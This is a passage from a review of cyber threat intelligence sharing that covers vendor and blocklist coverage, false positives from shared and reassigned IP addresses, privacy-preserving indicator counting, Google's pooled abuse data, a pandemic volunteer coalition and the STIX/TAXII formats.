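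This is fairly weak evidence that the usual measures don't matter to readers. Two thirds of the ratings were five stars, most rated reports had only one or two ratings, and readers tended not to rate reports that weren't relevant to them. The interviews are more informative. One reader rated a report higher if "it takes work out of my hands". Weekly summaries were unpopular because they turned up in many searches and contained little substance.

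### Does low overlap mean poor coverage?

Bouwman and colleagues think their results cast serious doubt on the vendors' coverage. Their case is stronger than the one against open lists because both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups, while two open lists may be meant to cover different things.

Vendor 2's coverage was probably far from complete, although the counts alone don't prove it. Vendors 1 and 2 together had about 3,700 different indicators in late 2018, and vendor 2 had about 3,400 of them. If no others existed, vendor 2's coverage would be 92%. But it missed 87% of the indicators vendor 1 found, which would be strange for a vendor with nearly complete coverage.

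Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish. They catch some, mark them and release them, and then see what share of a second catch has marks. If the two vendors had found their indicators independently from a single population, vendor 2's coverage would be about the 13% of vendor 1's list that it also had. Vendor 1's coverage would be about 1.3%, and the population would contain roughly 26,000 indicators:

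estimated population = (340 × 3,400) / 44 ≈ 26,000

These figures are rough because the vendors' findings weren't independent. Real coverage was lower if both tended to notice the most conspicuous servers, and higher if they had customers in different countries and attackers used separate servers in each. Wrong entries also distort the estimate, because two vendors are unlikely to make the same mistake. But these errors would have to be very large for both vendors to have had good coverage. Inconsistent naming doesn't explain the low estimates either, because the calculation doesn't use names.

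A vendor might reply that customers are paying to understand their attackers and that the lists are an extra. The interviews partly support this. All 14 interviewees valued context, and eight mentioned being able to ask a vendor's analysts questions. A good description of how a group breaks into banks can be useful even if the vendor knows few of the group's servers.

But 13 of the 14 also used the data to detect attacks on their networks, and a missing indicator matters for detection. Understanding also depends on coverage, because a vendor that sees a small part of a group's activity may misjudge the rest. The bank's test shows that an expensive vendor can get an attacker completely wrong.

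The buyers' lack of concern doesn't show that coverage is adequate either, because they get constant feedback about false alarms and hardly any about misses. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time the same day, and everyone knows which feed caused it. When a feed misses an attack, there is no alarm, and anyone who discovers the attack months later may not think to blame the feed. I expect the same bias in any exchange whose members judge it by the messages they receive.

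Bouwman and colleagues suspect that the vendors don't know their own coverage either. They compare the market to the anti-phishing market about a decade earlier, when each company thought it was protecting its clients well but missed most attacks. Those companies eventually accepted that sharing data with competitors worked better.

### Counting indicators without revealing them

*Customer-oriented ranking of cyber threat intelligence service providers* (Noor, Anwar and colleagues, 2020) tries to help customers choose a vendor, using criteria such as the threats each one covers, the kinds of information it offers and its price. A customer can't tell from those criteria whether two vendors are selling the same indicators. Three vendors with 10,000 indicators each might have only 20,000 different ones between them, but no vendor will show its list to someone who hasn't paid.

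Vos, Erkin and Doerr (2021), in *Compare Before You Buy*, devised a protocol that estimates the number of different indicators without revealing the lists. Vos (2021), in *Minimally-Interactive Protocols for Privacy-Preserving Set and Multiset Operations Between Multiple Parties*, explains how it works:

1. The participants agree on a row of, say, 50,000 slots and a public formula that assigns every possible indicator to a slot. Each vendor marks the slots for its own indicators. Two vendors that list the same address therefore mark the same slot.
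2. Each vendor encrypts its slots one by one. An unmarked slot becomes an encrypted zero and a marked slot becomes an encrypted random number. Nobody else can tell them apart.
3. One participant acts as coordinator and adds up the encrypted values for each slot, which this type of encryption allows without decrypting them. A total of zero means that no vendor marked the slot, because random numbers practically never cancel out.
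4. Each participant's key adds a layer of encryption to the totals. The other participants take turns to shuffle the slots, remove their own layer and disguise what remains, so that nobody can follow a slot through the shuffle. The coordinator then removes the last layer.
5. The coordinator counts the totals that aren't zero. This gives the number of marked slots but not their original positions, so the coordinator can't work out which addresses they stand for.

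Different indicators sometimes land in the same slot, so the number of marked slots, F, is too low. With m slots, the correction is:

estimated number of different indicators = −m × ln(1 − F/m)

If 16,484 of 50,000 slots are marked, the estimate is 20,000. With two vendors, the buyer can then add the lengths of their lists and subtract the estimate to get the overlap.

For three vendors with 20,000 different indicators between them, the protocol took less than six seconds with 10,000 slots, and the estimates had a standard deviation of about 250. With 50,000 slots, it took 34 seconds and the standard deviation fell to 62. Vos ran all the participants on one computer, so a real network would add some delay. A vendor can encrypt its list once and reuse the encrypted version, but it has to take part in every new count, so it can refuse any of them.

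For a customer who already had vendor 2, the count would have shown that vendor 1 added only about 300 indicators to some 3,400. It couldn't have shown whether those indicators were correct, current or relevant to the customer, whether they were worth $100,000, or how many hours of analysts' time they would save or waste. A vendor could also make its list look more valuable by adding invented addresses, since nobody else would have them. Vos leaves open whether the protocol can be made safe against participants who break the rules.

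Members of an exchange could use similar methods to find out what they have in common. CIRCL (2024), a Luxembourg incident response centre, planned to add private matching to MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat data. It hoped this would let members use information that confidentiality or the law had kept them from sharing.

Private matching can leak information even if everyone follows the rules. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks by participants who obey a protocol but choose their inputs strategically, including attacks on protocols that reveal only a count. Suppose a participant runs an exact count twice and adds one address to its list the second time. If the total doesn't rise, another participant already has that address. An attacker who got into the exchange could use this to check whether anyone had discovered a particular server.

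## False alarms and outdated entries in open blocklists

Most of the buyers Bouwman and colleagues interviewed wanted indicators clean enough to load straight into automated systems. Many network operators already use blocklists this way. For *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues surveyed 65 operators with networks of 100 to more than 10 million users. They found that 85% of the operators used outside blocklists, on average ten public and two paid ones, and 59% used lists to block traffic directly.

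In direct blocking, a firewall downloads the list and drops all traffic from the addresses on it, without anyone reviewing each entry. An innocent person at a listed address finds that a website won't load or that their emails never arrive, and may never learn why. The operator probably doesn't notice the mistake, because a blocked customer looks much like a blocked attacker in the firewall's log.

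### One address, several people

IPv4 addresses, the older type, have run short, so internet providers often put many customers behind one address. If one customer's computer sends spam, everyone behind that address looks like a spammer. Ramanathan and colleagues describe a user who had to solve puzzles to reach any website hosted by Cloudflare, a company that protects sites from attacks, because someone sharing the address was running a spam campaign. Cloudflare advised users in such cases to get a new address, which many people can't do or can't afford.

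Addresses also pass from one customer to the next, as the florist's did, because providers assign them temporarily. *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Griffioen's doctoral dissertation (2022), cites a study in which infected machines in Brazil had an average of 1.3 addresses a day. Once an infected machine changes address, the old blocklist entry no longer stops it and instead blocks the next customer given that address.

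Li and colleagues checked 47 feeds for accuracy by looking for unreachable addresses and big websites rather than home connections, so their checks weren't designed to find these mistakes.

### Three weeks from first activity to listing

Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020), in *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, followed 17 open feeds for 14 months and another 7 for 7 months, ending in February 2019. Together the feeds contained 1,383,040 indicators. The smallest listed 19 addresses and the largest, Blocklist.de, 944,622.

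The study used traffic records from a tier 1 operator, one of the very large networks that carry traffic for other networks, to find out when each address had become active. The records show which addresses exchanged traffic and when, but they cover only one packet in 8,192.

Old traffic to a listed address isn't necessarily malicious, since a legitimate business may have used the address before a criminal rented it. The same infected machines contact a botnet's control server repeatedly, while an ordinary website's visitors keep changing. Griffioen and colleagues therefore worked back from the day of listing and counted the malicious period as starting where the set of connecting machines changed abruptly.

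On average, an address had been active for 21 days before a feed listed it. CI Army took about half as long, most feeds around a month, and the slowest two, Talos and PhishTank, 65 to 80 days. The delay must have come from noticing the addresses or deciding to list them rather than from slow publishing, because about two thirds of updates came at least daily and a third came at least hourly.

Griffioen's average delay of 21 days is much longer than the median of one to three days that Li and colleagues found for most scanning feeds. Part of the difference arises because entries that arrive months late raise an average but barely affect a median. The two studies also covered different threats and used different references. Griffioen considers 21 days a lower bound, because the sampling can miss an address's first, quiet days, and an attacker who appears to be new may simply have moved from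 another address.

The method suits control servers better than machines that attack others. An attacking machine contacts many different victims, so there is less reason to expect a stable set of contacts. Most of the addresses came from Blocklist.de, which collects reports of attacks, so I trust the exact figure less than the finding that delays often run to weeks.

Griffioen and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how much traffic an address attracts before a feed lists it. For most feeds, the median address had reached between 49,000 and 82,000 connections before it was listed. These figures are rough because they are six to ten sampled records multiplied by 8,192. Dshield's addresses had typically attracted 30 to 100 times as much traffic as those on other lists, so it probably missed quieter attackers.

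Sensitivity also seemed to vary by region. About 40% of GreenSnow's addresses were in China, and more than 40% of MalwareConfig's were in Turkey, though MalwareConfig had only 19 addresses. Griffioen and colleagues attribute such patterns to where each provider has its sensors. They couldn't rule out that some threats really cluster in certain countries, because nobody knows the true distribution of threats.

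### Websites that share a listed address

To estimate collateral damage, Griffioen and colleagues looked up about 277 million domain names every day and counted how many pointed to each IP address on the day a feed listed it. A firewall that blocks the address cuts its users off from all of those sites.

The number of domains hosted at each listed address varied widely by feed. On BruteForceBlocker, Talos, CruzIT, CI Army and Rutgers, more than half of the addresses had no domains, and 80% had fewer than six. On Bambenek, which lists botnet control servers among other things, 16% of the addresses had fewer than 50 domains, and half had 100 or more. One listed address belonged to a large hosting company and served more than 900,000 domains.

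A feed compiled from human analysts' blogs and reports also did badly. Analysts may mention an address because it helps explain an attack, without meaning that anyone should block it. Software that extracts the address for a firewall leaves out the context that made it useful to a reader.

Some of the affected domains were probably malicious themselves, so the counts overstate the harm to legitimate sites. The counts also leave out home users, because a home connection usually has no domain pointing to it. An address shared by dozens of households would therefore have added nothing to the counts.

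### Finding the people behind an address

Ramanathan and colleagues looked for those households on 151 public blocklists. They collected the lists for 39 days in 2019 and 44 days in 2020, and found 2.2 million different addresses.

To detect addresses that several people were using at once, they wrote a crawler for BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users help each other find other users. When the crawler found one address with several port numbers, which could mean several people or one person whose port had changed, it sent a message to every port. Replies from different ports with different user identifiers showed that at least two people were using the address at that moment.

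To detect addresses that providers reassign from one customer to another, the study used 16 months of logs from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices, mostly on customers' own connections. It kept the 629 of 15,703 devices that had stayed with one network, used at least eight addresses, and changed address about once a day or more. It assumed that the block of 256 addresses around each address these devices used was reassigned in the same way. Providers don't publish the real boundaries of the ranges they reassign, so some of these blocks will be too large and others too small.

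| | All listed addresses | Shared at the same time | Changing hands daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses found | 2.2 million | 29,700 | 22,700 |
| Blocklists with at least one | 151 | 90 | 79 |
| Average time on a list | 9 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| Removed within two days | 42% | 60% | 77.5% |

The reused addresses make up at most 2.4% of the total, but both methods could examine only a small part of the internet. The BitTorrent method detects a shared address only if two people behind it use BitTorrent at the same time, and the Atlas devices are mostly in Europe and North America. Only 53,700 listed addresses were in blocks where an Atlas device had appeared, and 42% of those were in blocks where addresses were reassigned daily. That percentage is too high for the internet as a whole, because devices that frequently change address appear in more blocks. The true share is probably between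 2.4% and 42%.

If an address gets a new user every day, a three-day listing mostly affects the wrong people. Most of the shared addresses left the lists quickly, but their average stay was slightly longer than the average for all addresses, so a minority must have stayed for a long time. Some were listed for all 44 days of the second collection period, and possibly longer.

The crawler found only two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses and fewer than ten at 97.8%, with a maximum of 78. These counts are lower bounds because they exclude anyone who wasn't using BitTorrent. According to the paper's summary, blocklisting can affect as many as 78 users for as many as 44 days, but these are separate maximums that may not belong to the same address. The study also did not observe anyone being blocked. The harm depends on which networks used the lists and how they used them.

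Operators seem to recognise the problem. Of the 34 who answered a question about it, 26 said that changing addresses made blocklists less accurate, and 19 said that shared addresses did. One operator checked its own addresses against blocklists before assigning them to new customers.

*Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), a summary of the study on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry, recommends putting reused addresses on a separate greylist. A mail server that greylists a sender rejects the first message but accepts it when the sender tries again, which legitimate servers do and a lot of spam software doesn't. Ramanathan and colleagues would still block reused addresses outright during a flood of attack traffic, when letting it in could harm everyone on the network.

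### When an entry should lapse

If a list's maintainer leaves expiry to the recipient and the recipient never sets a date, every address stays blocked forever.

Maintainers vary widely in how quickly they remove entries. *FeedMeter* (Rüedlinger, Klauser and colleagues, 2024) reported on more than 150 open feeds. In about half of the feeds analysed, more than 75% of the entries were over 60 days old. In 15 feeds, 90% of the removed entries had been taken down within three days of being listed, while in 53 others more than half had stayed for over 100 days. About 15% of the feeds almost never removed anything.

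Old entries can still be useful. *Improving the Accuracy of Blocklists by Aggregation and Address Reuse Detection* (Ramanathan, 2020) points out that historical lists can catch addresses that are used maliciously again. Threats also last for different lengths of time. Griffioen and colleagues found that traffic to addresses on BruteForceBlocker stopped within two weeks of listing on average, while more than half of those on Botvrij, a list of only 95 addresses, were active for at least another 79 days.

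An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a feed lists 100 malicious addresses, and every ten days half of the remaining malicious ones pass to innocent users for good. A firewall could block each address for 10, 30 or 90 days:

| Days blocked | Malicious address-days blocked | Malicious address-days let through | Innocent address-days blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 721 | 721 | 279 |
| 30 | 1,262 | 180 | 1,738 |
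| 90 | 1,440 | 3 | 7,560 |

Extending a block from 10 to 30 days stops most of the attacks that the shorter block misses, but adds about 1,460 days of blocking innocent people. Extending it again to 90 days stops hardly any more attacks and adds another 5,800 days of blocking innocent people.

The best cut-off depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an address is still malicious, M the cost of letting an attacker through for a day, and F the cost of blocking an innocent user for a day. Blocking is worthwhile as long as

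p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the entry should lapse when p falls to 50%, which is after 10 days in this example. If letting an attacker through is nine times as harmful as the other mistake, the entry should lapse when p falls to 10%, after about 33 days.

A missed attack harms the operator, while much of the harm from a wrongful block falls on someone else. An operator that considers only harm to itself will therefore block for too long, and AI developers that act on each other's lists of banned users would have a similar incentive.

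A single validity period for all entries is bound to be wrong for many of them. *Actionable Intelligence*, a blog post for practitioners, recommends setting the period by source and indicator type, with shorter periods for cloud addresses. It also recommends making automatic deletions reversible.

### Repeating the measurements

Rüedlinger and colleagues object that many evaluations of feeds describe only one point in time, or rely on data or algorithms that outsiders can't inspect. Both criticisms apply to Griffioen and colleagues' timing results. The traffic records belong to an unnamed operator, which anonymised them with a secret key, so nobody else can redo the analysis. Ramanathan and colleagues published their crawler, scripts and the reused addresses they found, so others can repeat their method, although the addresses may since have been reassigned to other users.

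Rüedlinger and colleagues built FeedMeter, a platform that collected open feeds from March 2018 to April 2022 and calculated eight measures from public data. They ran most of the analysis on two six-month periods a year apart and put the results on a public website.

The general findings changed little between the two periods. Entries that appeared in only one feed made up 77% of the total in the first period and 78% in the second. Findings about individual feeds were less stable. The median share of Chinese addresses in GreenSnow was 41% in the first period, close to what Griffioen and colleagues had seen two years earlier, but 21% in the second. Brazil's share of a list of email attackers fell from 56% to 17%. Anyone choosing a feed based on an old study could easily be misled.

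Because FeedMeter relies on public data, it has no traffic records to show when an attack began and can only compare the feeds' timing with each other. Rüedlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are better at identifying bad feeds than good ones.

For domain names, Rüedlinger and colleagues partly solved this problem with public registration data. If a feed lists a domain within days of its registration, the domain can't have been used in attacks for months beforehand. On a commercial feed's spam list, 37% of the domains had been registered no more than three days before the feed added them. The feed also scored well on most of the other measures, and Rüedlinger and colleagues took this as evidence that the measures work. That argument assumes the feed was good to begin with, which Bouwman and colleagues' findings on expensive vendors give some reason to doubt.

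## Pooled abuse data: six Google services and a pandemic volunteer group

One organisation's sighting of an attacker could still help another, even if lists overlap little. Two studies measured how often it does, in settings where some of the usual obstacles to sharing were missing. One used data that all belonged to Google, and the other examined a free exchange that thousands of volunteers joined during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

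### Reducing six kinds of abuse to an address

For *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (2016), Thomas, Amira and colleagues pooled two weeks of abuse reports from April 2015. The reports covered spam sent to Gmail users, fake likes and subscriptions on YouTube, spam comments, automated account creation, websites that spread malware, and failed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that help tell people from programs.

These reports weren't directly comparable, because Gmail classifies messages, YouTube classifies accounts and the malware scanner classifies web pages. But all six services could identify the IP address behind the abuse. For each service, Thomas and colleagues recorded how much activity came from each address each day and what fraction of it the service labeled abusive. This made the reports comparable but removed much of their context, such as which accounts had acted together.

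The pool contained 45 million addresses. Gmail reported almost 20 million of them, while the malware scanner reported only 49,000. Thomas and colleagues also used logs from hundreds of millions of signed-in users to see who else was using the same addresses.

### Few shared addresses, but busy ones

Only 6% of the abusive addresses attacked two or more services on the same day, but they produced between 5% and 43% of the abuse at each service.

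An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose attackers create 1,000 fake accounts from 200 addresses in one day, and 12 of those addresses also appear on another service's list. The lists share 6% of the addresses, but if those 12 created 430 of the accounts, the other service's list would have caught 43% of the abuse. Thomas and colleagues therefore measured traffic as well as addresses:

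share of A's abuse caught by B's list = abuse of A from addresses that B also reported that day / all abuse of A

For each kind of abuse, the table shows which other service's list caught the most. The last column counts only addresses where more than 90% of the activity on the other service was abusive.

| Abuse | Most useful other list | Share caught | Share caught by mostly abusive addresses |
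|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | Failed CAPTCHAs | 43% | 10% |
| Spam comments | Fake YouTube engagement | 14% | 1% |
| Failed CAPTCHAs | Gmail spam | 13% | 10% |
| Fake YouTube engagement | Spam comments | 10% | 3% |
| Malware hosting | Gmail spam | 7% | 2% |
| Gmail spam | Failed CAPTCHAs | 5% | 2% |

(The paper's introduction says that other services could catch up to 13% of Gmail spam. In the chart, 13% is the share of failed CAPTCHAs that Gmail's list catches.)

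The 43% overstates the value of sharing because Google uses CAPTCHAs when people create accounts, so a single attempt to register accounts in bulk can put an address on both the CAPTCHA and fake-account lists. Such a match is closer to a duplicate record than to a warning from another service. The next best list caught 15% of fake accounts. Thomas and colleagues put the benefit for an average service at 14% of its abuse, but for the five kinds of abuse other than fake accounts, the best list caught only about 10% on average.

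These figures include only abuse that the target service detected itself, so we can't use them to estimate how much undetected abuse another service's list would have revealed, which is what a company joining an exchange would most like to know. If an address attacked two services and only one detected it, the study counts it as attacking one. Thomas and colleagues argue that the lists would help a new product with weak defences more than an established one, which seems right, but they didn't test it.

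### Too many innocent users to block

Most of the listed addresses weren't safe to block, because only 38% carried nothing but abuse. The worst 1% were even less likely to be purely abusive. In one day, 67% of the addresses in the user logs served at least two devices, and 21% served at least five.

If Google had used one service's list to filter traffic to another, it would have blocked 6% to 16% of legitimate new users and up to 5% of legitimate YouTube engagement. These are upper limits, because some of the apparently innocent traffic may have been undetected abuse.

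The chart shows exactly the same percentages for new accounts with and without the restriction to addresses with more than 90% abuse, although blocking only those addresses should have reduced the harm. The chart may be mistaken, or it may reflect a real problem that Thomas and colleagues describe. The people behind an address use different services, so an address that sends Gmail nothing but spam may have dozens of ordinary YouTube users.

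They conclude that a service should use another service's reports as one signal among many in its own detection software, and shouldn't block anything based on those reports alone.

### Attackers specialise and move on

Thomas and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low overlap. The first is that attackers specialise. Most addresses were involved in only one kind of abuse, although someone who controls an infected computer could use it for several, such as spam and fake likes. The kinds of abuse also differed by region. The United States had 41% of the addresses that hosted malware, while India had the largest share of those that created fake accounts, at 10%.

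Some of the attackers who look like separate specialists may be connected. Merchants create accounts in bulk and sell them, so the buyer may post spam weeks later from a different address. Thomas and colleagues would have missed that connection because they compared addresses within the same 24 hours. They chose the short window because addresses change hands so quickly, but it means their data can't distinguish well between unrelated criminals and those working at different stages of one business.

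The second explanation is that attackers don't use an address for long. Two thirds of the abusive addresses were active on only one day of the two weeks. Reassignment by internet providers doesn't seem to explain this, even though a device that was online every day went through 20 addresses on average. Thomas and colleagues picked out addresses where the same legitimate user had stayed for at least seven days, which suggests that the provider hadn't reassigned them. Leaving aside email spam and malware hosting, attackers used 72% to 80% of these stable addresses on only one day, compared with 75% to 80% of all addresses.

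So attackers seem to stop using an address even when it hasn't passed to a new user. They can abandon AI accounts in the same way, so lists of banned accounts could lose their value quickly even if they don't start flagging innocent people.

Warnings about some servers and addresses would have remained useful, however. Almost half of the servers that hosted malware stayed active for at least a week, and among the busiest 1% of spam-sending addresses, 52% sent spam every day.

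### Victims who resemble each other

Gmail and YouTube face different kinds of abuse, and organisations that face the same kind might learn more from each other. Soldo, Le and Markopoulou, in *Predictive Blacklisting as an Implicit Recommendation System* (2009), studied organisations that send their firewall logs to DShield, a volunteer collection point. They reasoned that prediction is limited to attackers that some victim has already logged. This limit was much higher with everyone's logs than with one organisation's own, so sharing could improve prediction a lot.

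Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018), in *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, tested how much of that gain organisations could get and how many false positives came with it. They took logs from 70 regular contributors and used five days of data to predict which blocks of 256 IP addresses would attack each organisation on the sixth. When they rebuilt the method of Soldo and his co-authors, which pools all the logs, the number of correct predictions almost doubled, but false positives increased between 5-fold and 50-fold, depending on how many similar organisations the method drew on. The share of predictions that were correct fell from about 18% when organisations used only their own logs to about 8% with pooling.

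The false positives include attackers who were inactive that day, so the real error rate is lower. The methods can still be compared because the same rule applied to all of them.

Narrower sharing did better. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito, 2015) had proposed that organisations first use private matching to count the attackers they have in common, then share details only with promising partners. It found that sharing data only on common attackers was almost as useful as sharing everything. Melis and colleagues combined this idea with a coordinator that groups similar organisations. In one of their best set-ups, correct predictions increased by 27% and false positives by 33%, so the proportion of predictions that were correct stayed at about 19%.

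That set-up covered only about a third of the organisations, because the rest weren't similar enough to any other. If partners share data only on attackers that both have already seen, they learn when a known attacker was active elsewhere, which helps them judge whether it will return. But they get no early warning of new attackers, which is the usual argument for sharing.

AI developers' products are more alike than Gmail and YouTube are, so these firewall results may better indicate what developers could gain from sharing with each other. The gain would still depend on whether the same people attack several developers.

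### Tips that lead to more accounts

A report that is too weak to justify a block can still be a good starting point for an investigation. The recipient may have records the sender cannot see that connect the reported item to others.

*ScamChatBot* (2024), a study of fraudsters who pose as technical support on social media, describes how researchers gave the social network X a list of 11,769 suspected scam accounts. X confirmed that more than 80% were abusive, then used its own tools to find and act against over 3 million linked accounts.

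The Global Signal Exchange, which began operating in January 2025, tries to do this on a large scale. *Let's Stop Chasing Ghosts* (Kaganovich, Naumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it holds over 1 billion web addresses, phone numbers and other traces of fraud, and has more than 100 participating organisations. Google, which helped set it up, uses the data as leads for investigators and to train its detection software, much as Thomas and colleagues had recommended ten years earlier. *NCA data disrupts 50,000 fraud accounts in Google tool* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Crime Agency shared 87 email addresses and 4 web addresses, which Google used to find nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts.

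These cases show that a small tip can be very useful to a recipient with good records, but they don't show how often that happens. The exchange published the British case itself and had an incentive to choose a favorable one. Google's *Leveraging AI through the Global Signal Exchange to tackle scams* (2025) reports that the company had taken in 16 million signals by May 2025, but that count doesn't show how many were useful.

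### Four thousand members and 47 contributors

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition depended on goodwill, whereas Google could order its services to cooperate. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at the company Sophos, founded the coalition on March 19, 2020, as a workspace on the chat service Slack. Criminals were exploiting the pandemic with fake health warnings and dubious protective equipment, and the coalition set out to list the domains they used. Anyone could join the coalition and download its list. Within three months it had over 4,000 members.

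Bouwman, who had led the study of two expensive vendors, joined the volunteer group with other researchers, and they told the members about their research. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) reports that activity peaked a week and a half after the group was founded and then declined. By July, members were writing fewer than ten public posts a day.

The coalition collected indicators mainly through a group on AlienVault's exchange. The group accepted 738 users, but only 47 ever submitted anything, and 10 made 90% of the submissions. The two most prolific worked to a fixed schedule, searching public records of newly registered domains and new website certificates for suspicious names. This is useful, but it isn't the same as a victim reporting an attack. Recipients often had to guess where an indicator came from.

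Bouwman and colleagues suggest that the coalition's size may have discouraged people from contributing. Members couldn't know who else was reading, and some may have feared that other firms would sell their findings. This remains a guess, because the researchers chose not to analyse the members' conversations, out of respect for the coalition's rules.

Volunteer projects, including open-source software, normally have a few heavy contributors and also get a lot of small contributions from occasional helpers. The coalition mostly lacked those small contributions. *Canary in Twitter Mine* (2023) shows how much occasional helpers can add. It collected reports of phishing from Twitter and kept those that could be confirmed as malicious. Twenty-five experts had written 15,263 of them, and 9,000 other users had written 17,577, typically one each. The non-experts also reported different things. For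 example, shortened web addresses made up 15.5% of their reports and 0.6% of the experts'. The non-experts didn't have to join anything or learn a format, and someone else checked their reports.

### A check that rejected new threats

Because anyone could join the coalition, volunteers at first checked members' submissions by hand. They couldn't keep up, so in April the administrators turned to VirusTotal. Domains flagged by at least 10 of its engines went on the list automatically. Those with 4 to 9 detections went to a small group of volunteers, and the administrators dropped the rest.

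VirusTotal has 84 engines for domains, but only 23 of them recognised more than 5% of the domains on the list. The ten-engine threshold therefore required nearly half of the useful engines to recognise a threat already. Sources overlap so little that a genuine new threat will rarely pass such a test. Only 5% of the domains that users submitted on AlienVault reached the list, where they made up 1.2% of the entries. Nearly all the rest came from companies such as Microsoft and Symantec.

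The companies' data passed more easily because it mostly described ordinary fraud that many engines recognised. Even so, Cofense found that its indicators were failing the test. The administrators trusted Cofense's reports, and they lowered the threshold for trusted sources.

The list soon lost its focus on the pandemic. Before the administrators reset it on April 12, up to 73% of its domains contained a pandemic-related word, such as "vaccine" or "mask". Afterwards the share was between 1.4% and 3.6%. Over the whole period, the word "whatsapp" appeared in more domains than all the pandemic words combined.

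Bouwman and colleagues blame the VirusTotal check for most of this drift, and the timing supports them. But the short early list wasn't necessarily better, because a domain with "mask" in its name may belong to a shop that sells masks. The researchers inspected 250 domains from the coalition's later list and 250 from a pandemic list by DomainTools, a security company. On the coalition's list, 2% were visibly engaged in pandemic-related abuse and 1% were legitimate. On the DomainTools list, 6% were visibly engaged in such abuse and 13% were legitimate, including a seller of welding equipment in Wuhan.

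In June the coalition introduced a program that let any member check a domain through Slack. PhishTank, a volunteer project that collects phishing sites, has worked similarly for years, but it has several people vote on each site. The coalition's program had no vote, and most of the active members had left by then.

### What the free list added

By July 1, 2020, the coalition had listed 46,832 domains. Bouwman and colleagues checked whether either of two parties had acted against them sooner: the companies that register domains and can disable them, and Google Safe Browsing, the service behind the warnings in major browsers.

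| | All listed domains | Domains with a pandemic-related word |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 46,832 | 1,229 |
| Existing defences acted before the coalition listed them | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Google Safe Browsing flagged them at some point | 60.6% | 24.6% |

For most domains, the coalition was too late to add much. Google Safe Browsing flagged 96% of the domains it caught before the coalition did. The coalition did better on pandemic-related domains, which it was founded to track. For three quarters of these, the defences in the table acted after the coalition or not at all.

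After April 12, almost every domain on the volunteers' list had at least four detections on VirusTotal, and most had ten or more, so several security companies already knew about them. The vetting rule makes it very unlikely that the volunteers found hundreds of threats that nobody else knew about. But the companies' knowledge hadn't reached ordinary browser users or led anyone to disable the domains.

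The coalition's measured coverage of pandemic-related threats also depends on how many detections a domain needs to count as malicious. Bouwman and colleagues searched a large record of internet name lookups for domains with pandemic-related words. They found 610 that at least 10 engines flagged, and the coalition had listed 535 of them, or 88%. But another 5,767 domains had between 4 and 10 detections, and many may have been malicious too.

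The best evidence that the list was useful comes from Quad9, a free public name server that blocks malicious domains. Quad9 already used at least 18 sources of threat intelligence, but in the weeks before it adopted the list, its coverage of the coalition's domains fell as low as 30%. On May 6 it began to block almost all of them. It had already covered at least 70% of the pandemic-related domains, so most of the gain came from ordinary phishing sites. The coalition had drifted from its purpose and found little that was new, but by combining what several companies knew and sharing it for free, it protected people whom those companies' own products didn't reach.

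## STIX and TAXII, the common formats

Recipients of the pandemic coalition's list often had to guess where an indicator came from. A common format can help by giving each piece of context its own field, so the recipient's software can find it. The usual format for describing cyber threats is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the companion protocol that carries STIX records between organisations.

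The nonprofit MITRE and the US Department of Homeland Security developed STIX, and MITRE introduced it in 2012. The standards body OASIS now maintains both STIX and TAXII. Its members approved version 2.1 of each on June 10, 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

### One attack as five objects

A STIX record is a set of linked objects. The fake invoice at firm A installed a program that contacted a server at 203.0.113.7. If firm A names the program FakeBill and thinks a group it calls Paper Heron wrote it, the record needs five objects: an indicator for the address, an object for the malware, another for the attacker, and two relationships to connect them.

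The indicator could look like this (real identifiers are much longer):

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--1",
  "created": "2026-03-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-03-02T09:00:00.000Z",
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.7']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The pattern tells firm B's software what to look for. The first relationship links the indicator to the malware:

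```
{
  "type": "relationship",
  ...
  "relationship_type": "indicates",
  "source_ref": "indicator--1",
  "target_ref": "malware--1"
}
```

The second relationship has the type "authored-by" and links the malware to the attacker. The whole record amounts to a short chain:

203.0.113.7 → indicates → FakeBill → authored-by → Paper Heron

Relationships are separate objects so that other organisations can add their own. If firm B thinks a different group wrote FakeBill, it can publish a second "authored-by" relationship and state how confident it is, without changing firm A's record. Firm B can also publish a "sighting" when it sees the address on its own network, as in one of OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Examples*. Firm A then knows that the indicator is still current.

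OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) requires only the eight fields in the indicator above. Firm A may add a description, its own identity, the stage of the attack and an expiry date. If it leaves out the expiry date, the indicator stays valid indefinitely, and a firewall that relies only on the record will never unblock the florist.

Misuse intelligence from an AI developer would fit into STIX fairly well, because the standard already has objects for attackers, user accounts and web addresses. Failure reports would not fit well, because the STIX "incident" object, which OASIS describes as a stub, has only two specific fields, a name and a description. The model version, the agent's permissions and the way someone noticed the problem would all have to go into free text. An exchange can define extra fields, but other organisations' software can't interpret them unless it supports the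 same extension, and AI incident databases mostly use their own formats.

### Delivery over TAXII

Under OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), a server holds STIX objects in collections, and members' software reaches them over the same encrypted connection that secure websites use. Firm A's record would travel like this:

1. Firm A's software logs in to the group's server and posts the five objects to a collection. It can then ask whether the server accepted them.
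2. Once an hour, firm B's software asks the collection for everything added since its last request. It can ask for indicators only.
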